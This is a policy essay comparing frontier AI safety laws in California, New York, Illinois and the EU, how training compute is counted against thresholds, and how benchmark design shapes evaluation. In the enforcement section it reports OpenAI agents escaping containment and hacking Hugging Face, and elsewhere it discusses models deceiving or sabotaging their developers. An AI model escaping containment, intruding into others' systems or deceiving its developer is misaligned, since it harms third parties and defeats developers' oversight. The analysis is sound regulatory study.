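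Where New York's law differs from California's, it mostly favours the state. It gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and demand further reports or publications. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to name a reasonable schedule. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry.

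New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and a contact person. The office will publish a list of registered developers and divide its running costs among them. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

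Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor's report must explain each way the developer fell short of the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

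The audit covers the company's compliance, but the company sets much of what it must comply with. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. An auditor could therefore approve a company that carefully follows a weak framework. The auditor can use its recommendations to criticise a practice that the law permits, but this is a modest remedy. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and it makes the redactions.

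Two bills that New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026 would address these weaknesses. Under New York State Senate bill S. 10373 (2026), a verifier would see unredacted documents, judge whether each redaction was lawful, look for public statements that contradicted its findings, and publish the summary itself. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. New York State Senate bill S. 10456 (2026) would require the state to set minimum standards for the frameworks, so developers would share control over what to measure with a regulator.

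### Approved verifiers in California

California returned to outside checks in September 2026, a year after SB 53, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813. The law lets the state designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents it as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. According to CIO Dive, it sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

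The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent. The choice of what to measure could therefore pass from the developer to the auditor, and the state would influence it only indirectly. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

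A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. (Experiments in other industries bear on whether such safeguards are enough when the client pays.) The agency can withdraw a designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor records.

The law doesn't require any developer to use these organisations. The main legal incentive is that an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues the developer over harm from an AI system. Companies with good practices may find that worthwhile, but those with bad practices can decline, and customers may not notice the missing audit.

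### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

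Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A European developer therefore can't lawfully avoid having results by not testing, but it still has a lot of freedom in choosing the tests.

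A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It still writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in independent external evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

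The EU's AI Office receives full frameworks and a detailed report on each model. The public is entitled to much less. Under the Code, companies are expected to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial or security information. The EU depends more on officials than California, whose system relies more on outside readers.

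On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

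The table compares the five regimes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same thresholds | Auditors that want state designation | Developers of general-purpose models; strictest duties usually start above 10^25 operations |
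| **Who writes the standard** | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer; a state office can add reporting rules | The developer, on set topics | The auditor proposes methods; the state sets criteria for auditors | EU legislators set duties, the Code adds detail, and the developer writes a framework |
| **What is public** | Framework and a report on each model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Criteria for designation | Summaries, where necessary to address risk |
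| **What government gets in confidence** | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | The same | Similar reports | No new reports from developers | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| **Possible redactions** | Trade secrets, security, public safety and material that other laws protect | The same | Sensitive parts of the audit report | Same grounds as SB 53, for verifiers' annual reports | Sensitive commercial and security details |
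| **Who checks** | Attorney General, with help from whistleblowers | Financial Services office and Attorney General | Auditor that the developer hires; Attorney General | State agency checks the auditors | The Commission, which can run its own tests |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of designation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

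Under all three state laws, the developer still decides what to measure and who runs the test. It also decides who gets access to its models, although Illinois will require it to open its records to an auditor. The states have taken more control over what the developer publishes than over any of these decisions. They also impose consequences when a developer breaks a promise, but not when it finds a danger. A model could reach its developer's own highest risk level without any state ordering the developer to stop, unless the developer had promised in its framework to do so.

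### "Trust but verify"

Supporters call the Californian approach "trust but verify". The developer writes a framework, publishes it and applies it to its models. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the state can sue. This makes the developer's voluntary promises enforceable without requiring officials to decide what good promises would be.

The fullest defence comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies because they have much of the technical expertise, and on government bodies to check the companies' claims.

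Anthropic's models outgrew the automated research tasks, which supports the point about rapid change. If a 2025 statute had named those tasks, the company might still be running them just to satisfy the law.

The Carnegie account credits SB 53 with more verification than its text supports. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a system card. The Attorney General can investigate a company only with some reason to suspect it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. People also move between the companies, the state and the groups that advise it. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and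 one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

A second problem is that the penalty probably encourages developers to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if any of five tests gives a bad result, and another promises to "consider appropriate evidence". Only the first has given the Attorney General something definite to enforce, so it takes on more legal risk. Publication encourages more specific promises, since critics and customers can compare the two texts, but SB 53 sets no minimum that would stop both companies from becoming vaguer.

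People disagree about the law partly because they expect different things from it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks SB 53 is too weak. Both could be right, because Bailey's argument is persuasive against writing particular benchmarks into a statute but less so against audits, larger fines or a broader definition of an incident. None of these requires legislators to predict which test will matter next year.

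### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

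Outsiders could make the allegation only because the company had published its framework. But the company had also written the disputed sentence, so it could explain what it had intended, and the Act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith makes an ambiguous sentence easier to defend. A regulator with power to approve frameworks could have asked for clearer wording before the release.

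In a more serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider this serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to replace his earlier bill, SB 1047, with a narrower one. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

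The narrow definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the state's position. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which must meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without creating a duty to report. Legislators had limited some of these categories to cases of actual harm in the 2025 amendments, so this gap was at least partly deliberate.

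Under the EU's Code, by contrast, signatories would probably have had to report a similar attack within five days, because the Code lists cyberattacks involving a model among serious cybersecurity breaches. This suggests that California could cover such events without dictating how developers test their models.

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, he said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate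 safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and they are uncertain evidence for SB 53 itself. California's older consumer-protection laws already allow the Attorney General to sue over misleading or unlawful business conduct, and he learned of the Hugging Face incident even though the state saw no duty to report it under SB 53. So far, the episode is better evidence for the value of a prosecutor with general investigative powers than for that of the specialised reporting system.

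Outsiders can't easily judge that system because the incident reports are confidential. California's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Even then, a low number of reported incidents could mean that models are behaving well, that companies are failing to report, or that the definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

### Securities filings

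Investors have their own, much older disclosure regime. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business and the main risks to it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions. This figure was meant for investors, but it is also relevant to safety because one of Anthropic's own thresholds concerns the automation of its research.

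The share of code a model writes is still weak evidence about that threshold. A model may write most of the code while people choose the projects, notice the mistakes and decide what the results mean. The share also depends on what the company counts as a contribution, and it might count a routine edit the same as a difficult new algorithm. Independent accountants must audit a company's annual financial statements, but they usually don't audit an operating figure like this one.

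The legal consequences of a false statement are nevertheless more serious than under SB 53. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or is misleading because it omits a material fact, people who bought the shares can sue. The company generally can't escape liability by proving good faith. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have a financial reason to ask how the company produced its numbers. In Porter's account, railways and electricity companies put similar pressure on the Army Corps of Engineers.

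Securities law protects investors, though, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A danger that falls mainly on third parties matters only to the extent that it could cost the company money, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. SB 53 has the opposite emphasis, since it doesn't count a fall in share value toward the damage that can make a risk catastrophic. A developer can also avoid most securities disclosure duties by staying private. For a very large listed company, one model's test results may be too small a part of the business to be material.

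### Federal proposals

American developers still face state safety laws that a federal law could override. SB 53 will not apply where federal law overrides it, and it already lets California accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

Two bills from 2025 would change who controls AI safety measurements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law.

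## How training compute is counted and checked

The American state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets its at 10^25. No instrument measures a model's total, so the developer calculates it from records of its model or its hardware, after deciding which computing counts as training. Two people counting honestly could get totals on opposite sides of a threshold for the same model.

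### Two ways to count

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

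A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just under 10^26. But developers usually follow this first run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good answers. If that adds 15%, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

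training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would do 2.59 × 10^26 operations. At 35% utilisation the count is about 9.1 × 10^25, and at 40% it is about 1.04 × 10^26. The count reaches the 10^26 threshold at 38.6% utilisation, near the middle of the range Epoch considers typical.

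The six-operations count and the hardware formula are not always independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the six-operations count by what the chips could have done at full speed, so putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives the same count again. A direct reading from the chips can be higher, because chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory.

The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. It asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% and a record of the assumptions behind it. That margin is wider than any of the gaps in the example. A developer that reports 9 × 10^25 could have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26 and still met the standard.

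Larger errors come from misreading the inputs. Many big models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 500-billion-parameter model used only 50 billion per token, its count would fall to 9 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold. The formula also counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer had only 61 billion tokens but ran through them 164 times, so the right number for the formula is about 10 trillion.

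### What belongs in the count

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning counts under both rules, but several other items are harder to classify.

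**Synthetic data.** Developers often train one model on text generated by another. If that text isn't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, including any the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

This rule could decide the example above, even without any reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer used a model of the same size to generate 15 trillion tokens and kept 5 trillion of them. Generating each token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so the whole batch used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If only the kept tokens counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25. The Commission reasons that the developer had to produce the bad samples to find the good ones, though a developer might object that the discarded text contributed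 nothing to the model's training.

The exemption for public data is harder to defend. The Commission made it because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to tell apart from other text. But a developer could lower its compute count by publishing the data it generated.

The Commission leaves out computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. This is a big exemption. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes a researcher who describes the large companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". Officials have no standard ratio for estimating the missing part. Epoch AI compared final training runs with all research computing at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong. It expected companies that are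 catching up to need fewer experiments, but only MiniMax fitted that expectation.

Distillation lets a developer use relatively little compute to train a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's total, although the rule on synthetic data presumably covers the text the teacher generates for the student. A student can therefore gain much of the ability of a very large model and stay below the threshold. If a court read SB 53 in the same way, the developer of a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a frontier-model report for the student.

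Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that if the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for a company that modifies its model. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^25, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 if the developer had published the figure, but about 3.3 × 10^24 if nobody outside could estimate it.

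Neither law's count includes the computing a model uses to answer customers. Many recent models do better on difficult problems if they can reason for longer, so a developer can make a model more capable in practice after the count has ended.

The table sets these rules beside a stricter proposal from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

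| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Discarded runs | Exempt if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Count; basic research is a grey area |
| Training of a teacher model | Exempt | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the teacher was free and open |
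| Safety testing | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt if it doesn't also improve capabilities |
| Modification of an earlier model | New duties above one third of the original compute | Counts if material | Left to regulators |
| Use after release | Exempt | Not mentioned | Outside their definition of development |

### Seven principles for an accounting standard

Casper and colleagues want rules that are hard to game, practical for companies and do not penalise safety work. They propose seven:

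1. Count everything the developer spends on developing the model, including work that the final model did not strictly need.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger a duty.
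7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, another of the developer's models, which it had used to improve V3 by distillation. They conclude that the true cost was much higher. That seems right, but the correct total is hard to state because R1 was a further-trained version of V3, so adding the two models' full costs would count their shared base twice.

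The second principle has a loophole, which they notice. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download it as a freely available resource and leave its training compute out of the count. They suggest counting the compute used for anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began. A similar rule would fix the EU exemption for public synthetic data.

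Separate thresholds for compute and spending help because developers can substitute one for the other. For example, a company can pay people to write training data instead of generating it with a model, which costs more money but avoids a lot of computing. A company that shifted its spending to stay below one threshold would therefore be more likely to hit the other. SB 53 instead adds a $500 million revenue test to its compute threshold for the heavier duties, so they apply to fewer companies than they would under the compute threshold alone.

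The third principle is the hardest to apply. Training a model to refuse criminal requests is safety work, but the same training may also make the model better at following instructions. The developer would have to justify each exemption in its itemised report, and somebody with access to the developer's records would have to read the justification.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had already published guidance in May 2024 that recommended leaving discarded branches and repeated calculations out of the compute count. Casper and colleagues knew of no other public guidance when they wrote, and they thought these exclusions would let developers hide much of their work. Schreier, one of the three, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funded the other two. The Commission later exempted repeated calculations and most of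 what the Forum would call discarded branches.

SB 53 includes a mild version of the seventh principle. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI is the main source of training-compute figures for people outside AI companies. Its database covers more than 3,700 models. If a developer has published a figure, Epoch records it. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, because estimating from hardware usually involves guessing how much of the hardware's capacity was used.

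Epoch, for example, estimated the training compute of iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, from chip time. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, but did not say which number format it used. Epoch assumed that it used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and that the chip ran at 30% of that peak. This gave a total of 8.1 × 10^21 operations. For another model, MedBERT, uncertainty about the number format and whether training used special circuits on the chip could change the estimate fourfold.

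Some developers publish neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI then estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's scores. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute figures one at a time and estimated each one. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

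Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computing they do while answering also raises their scores. It warns researchers against using such estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, since that would be circular.

Epoch labels each record by its 90% range of error. The ranges below are for a model with a central estimate of 9 × 10^25.

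| Label | Possible error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times | 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 2.9 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^27 |

Even with the best label, the model's training compute could be above or below 10^26, and with a "likely" label it could also be above or below 10^25. Outside estimates can identify models that are far above a threshold, but they can't settle a dispute about one that is close.

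Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Epoch rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight entries had no compute figure, only reasons to think that the model was above the threshold. The list marked only one figure, for Inflection-2, as coming directly from the developer. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

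Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, was clearly over. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch's notes give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Nobody could tell from public evidence whether Claude Opus 4 would have met California's definition of a frontier model.

There are almost certainly many more such models now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 45 to 148), and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306). Both forecasts are extrapolations. They matter to developers and also to regulators, whose work and budgets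 would have to change if a threshold covered two models in one year and 80 a few years later. Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run of the time, which would keep the group smaller, but they would then need a reliable figure for that run.

In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Epoch AI also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate would bring the record to about 2.5 × 10^27. Growth at the very top may have slowed, but it seems more likely that developers have carried out larger runs and not published enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

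Disclosure has declined. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, developers have not directly reported the training compute of recent leading American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld the parameter count, training data size and training duration of several of their largest models, and these are the inputs to both formulas. The share of leading American developers that publish their training compute is therefore at or near zero. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which covers an index that scores companies on disclosure, lists training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque.

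This secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the prediction that training runs will cluster just below the thresholds. A group of models at 9.5 × 10^25 would be indistinguishable from a group at 1.2 × 10^26 in data with threefold errors. Only the developers' records, or a regulator's copies of them, could show the pattern.

### Who else could supply the figure

A large training run needs chips, buildings, electricity and money, so other companies know something about it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These firms must know how many chips OpenAI rented, of what type and for how long, which are most of the inputs to the hardware formula. A reporting duty would not have to cover many companies, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the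 end of 2025.

A cloud provider may not know what a developer did with its chips, because the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer users' queries, and a developer can spread one project across several providers. Providers also have a stake in AI development. Google trains its own models in its data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers' records would be most useful to a regulator that could compare them with what the developer reports.

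Chip makers know less about any single training run. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of global AI computing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Sales figures can be used to estimate the most computing the whole industry could do. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That figure gives almost no information about how any buyer divided its chips between models.

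Figures for a whole company have the same weakness. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It reported capacity in electrical power, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch converts the later figure into the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 35% utilisation, that many chips could do about 10^28 operations in 100 days, a hundred times California's threshold. This is a useful upper limit on what OpenAI could have trained, but it is far too high to show what it did train. Spending figures need the same caution because they can cover more than training. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving its customers.

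Governments could also ask for the figure before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that developers share the expected compute, the dates, a description of the training data, the expected capabilities, and the location and owner of the computing cluster. Officials could then check the answers against each other and question, for example, a plan to perform 10^27 operations on a cluster too small to finish them in the stated time.

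Belfield accepts that companies may consider these details commercially sensitive, since they reveal costs and likely release dates, and he would let companies give some of them only to governments. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield's cross-checks would be much better at catching a false number than a convenient decision about what to count, because a developer could leave out the teacher model's compute and still give figures that agree with each other.

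### The case for and against compute thresholds

Defenders of thresholds treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, can be verified by outsiders, and "can be measured early in the AI lifecycle". The last point is the strongest, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it trains a model, whereas test scores and alternative measures such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text) require a model to test.

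Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that a threshold also assumes a particular view of what risk is. If the law covers only the largest training runs, they argue, officials will come to treat size as the danger and neglect everything else. Their subject is American national security policy, and their best examples are military. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap chips. Researchers have also described a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Such systems would fall far below every compute threshold now in force.

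These examples are strong evidence against a security policy that relies on compute alone, but weaker evidence against the EU and state laws, which deal with general-purpose models and aren't meant to cover targeting software. The harder cases for those laws are general-purpose models that perform well with few resources. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because of careful data selection. Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any previous model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law review article, warns that such efficiency gains may make legal definitions based on compute unsustainable.

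Gupta and Reddie's objection applies much more to California's law than to the EU's. In the EU, compute creates a presumption that officials can correct, because the Commission can also designate smaller models. In California, an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the rules for frontier models even if it proves dangerous.

The choice of number is also partly a convention. The Commission's draft guidelines suggested 10^22 as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version raised this to 10^23. The Commission supported its choice with estimates for eight fairly small models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest had used more compute than the largest because its developer had trained it on eleven times as many tokens. The Commission was reasonably trying to find the point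 at which models become general, but its estimates concern model size and training compute and contain no evidence about harm.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that thresholds give power to the firms that hold the computing resources, because when compliance depends on assets that a few companies control, those companies influence what evidence exists and which risks get attention. They add that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small laboratories can. This cost argument fits the tiered export rules they discuss better than it fits SB 53, whose high threshold and revenue test spare small developers most of the work.

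The charge about evidence is much better supported. Developers can estimate their compute to within about 30%, but even good outside estimates can be off by a factor of three, and companies have been publishing less of the information outsiders need. Gupta and Reddie also note that the rules are unstable. The US Commerce Department announced export controls based on compute in January 2025 and said within four months that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could drop the rules easily because nobody had specified which harm the threshold was meant to prevent, but the change of administration explains the reversal at least as well.

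Training compute is hard to fake because 10^26 operations require many chips and a lot of electricity, and a company's suppliers will have records of both. But a developer can lower its count by moving work into a teacher model, publishing its synthetic data, or describing a discarded run as research, and each of these may be legal under the EU guidelines. An itemised report would let a regulator see these choices. The Commission currently expects developers to document their assumptions, while SB 53 doesn't require them to show how they reached the number or to publish it.

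## What studies of evaluation metrics show about who sets them

Evaluations, like compute counts, depend on many choices. Somebody has to decide what "reasoning" or "harm" means, write the questions, choose how to mark the answers and pick which results to publish, and each choice can change the score. Researchers have studied these choices by reviewing how people design tests and by running many models through many tests to see which results agree.

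### Tests that share a name

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of test design. It covers 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search, and used a language model to screen out most of those. Then 29 experts read the rest and answered 21 questions about each paper they kept.

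The designers of 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Designers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure in only 53% of cases, and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models in 16%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. They also come from academic papers, so they can't show whether a company's in-house test such as CoBench is better or worse.

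Some of the flaws are easy to miss. Several benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will do with awkward numbers. Another popular test, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did markedly worse on them, probably because the original questions were in the training data. The earlier scores overstated the models' ability at arithmetic.

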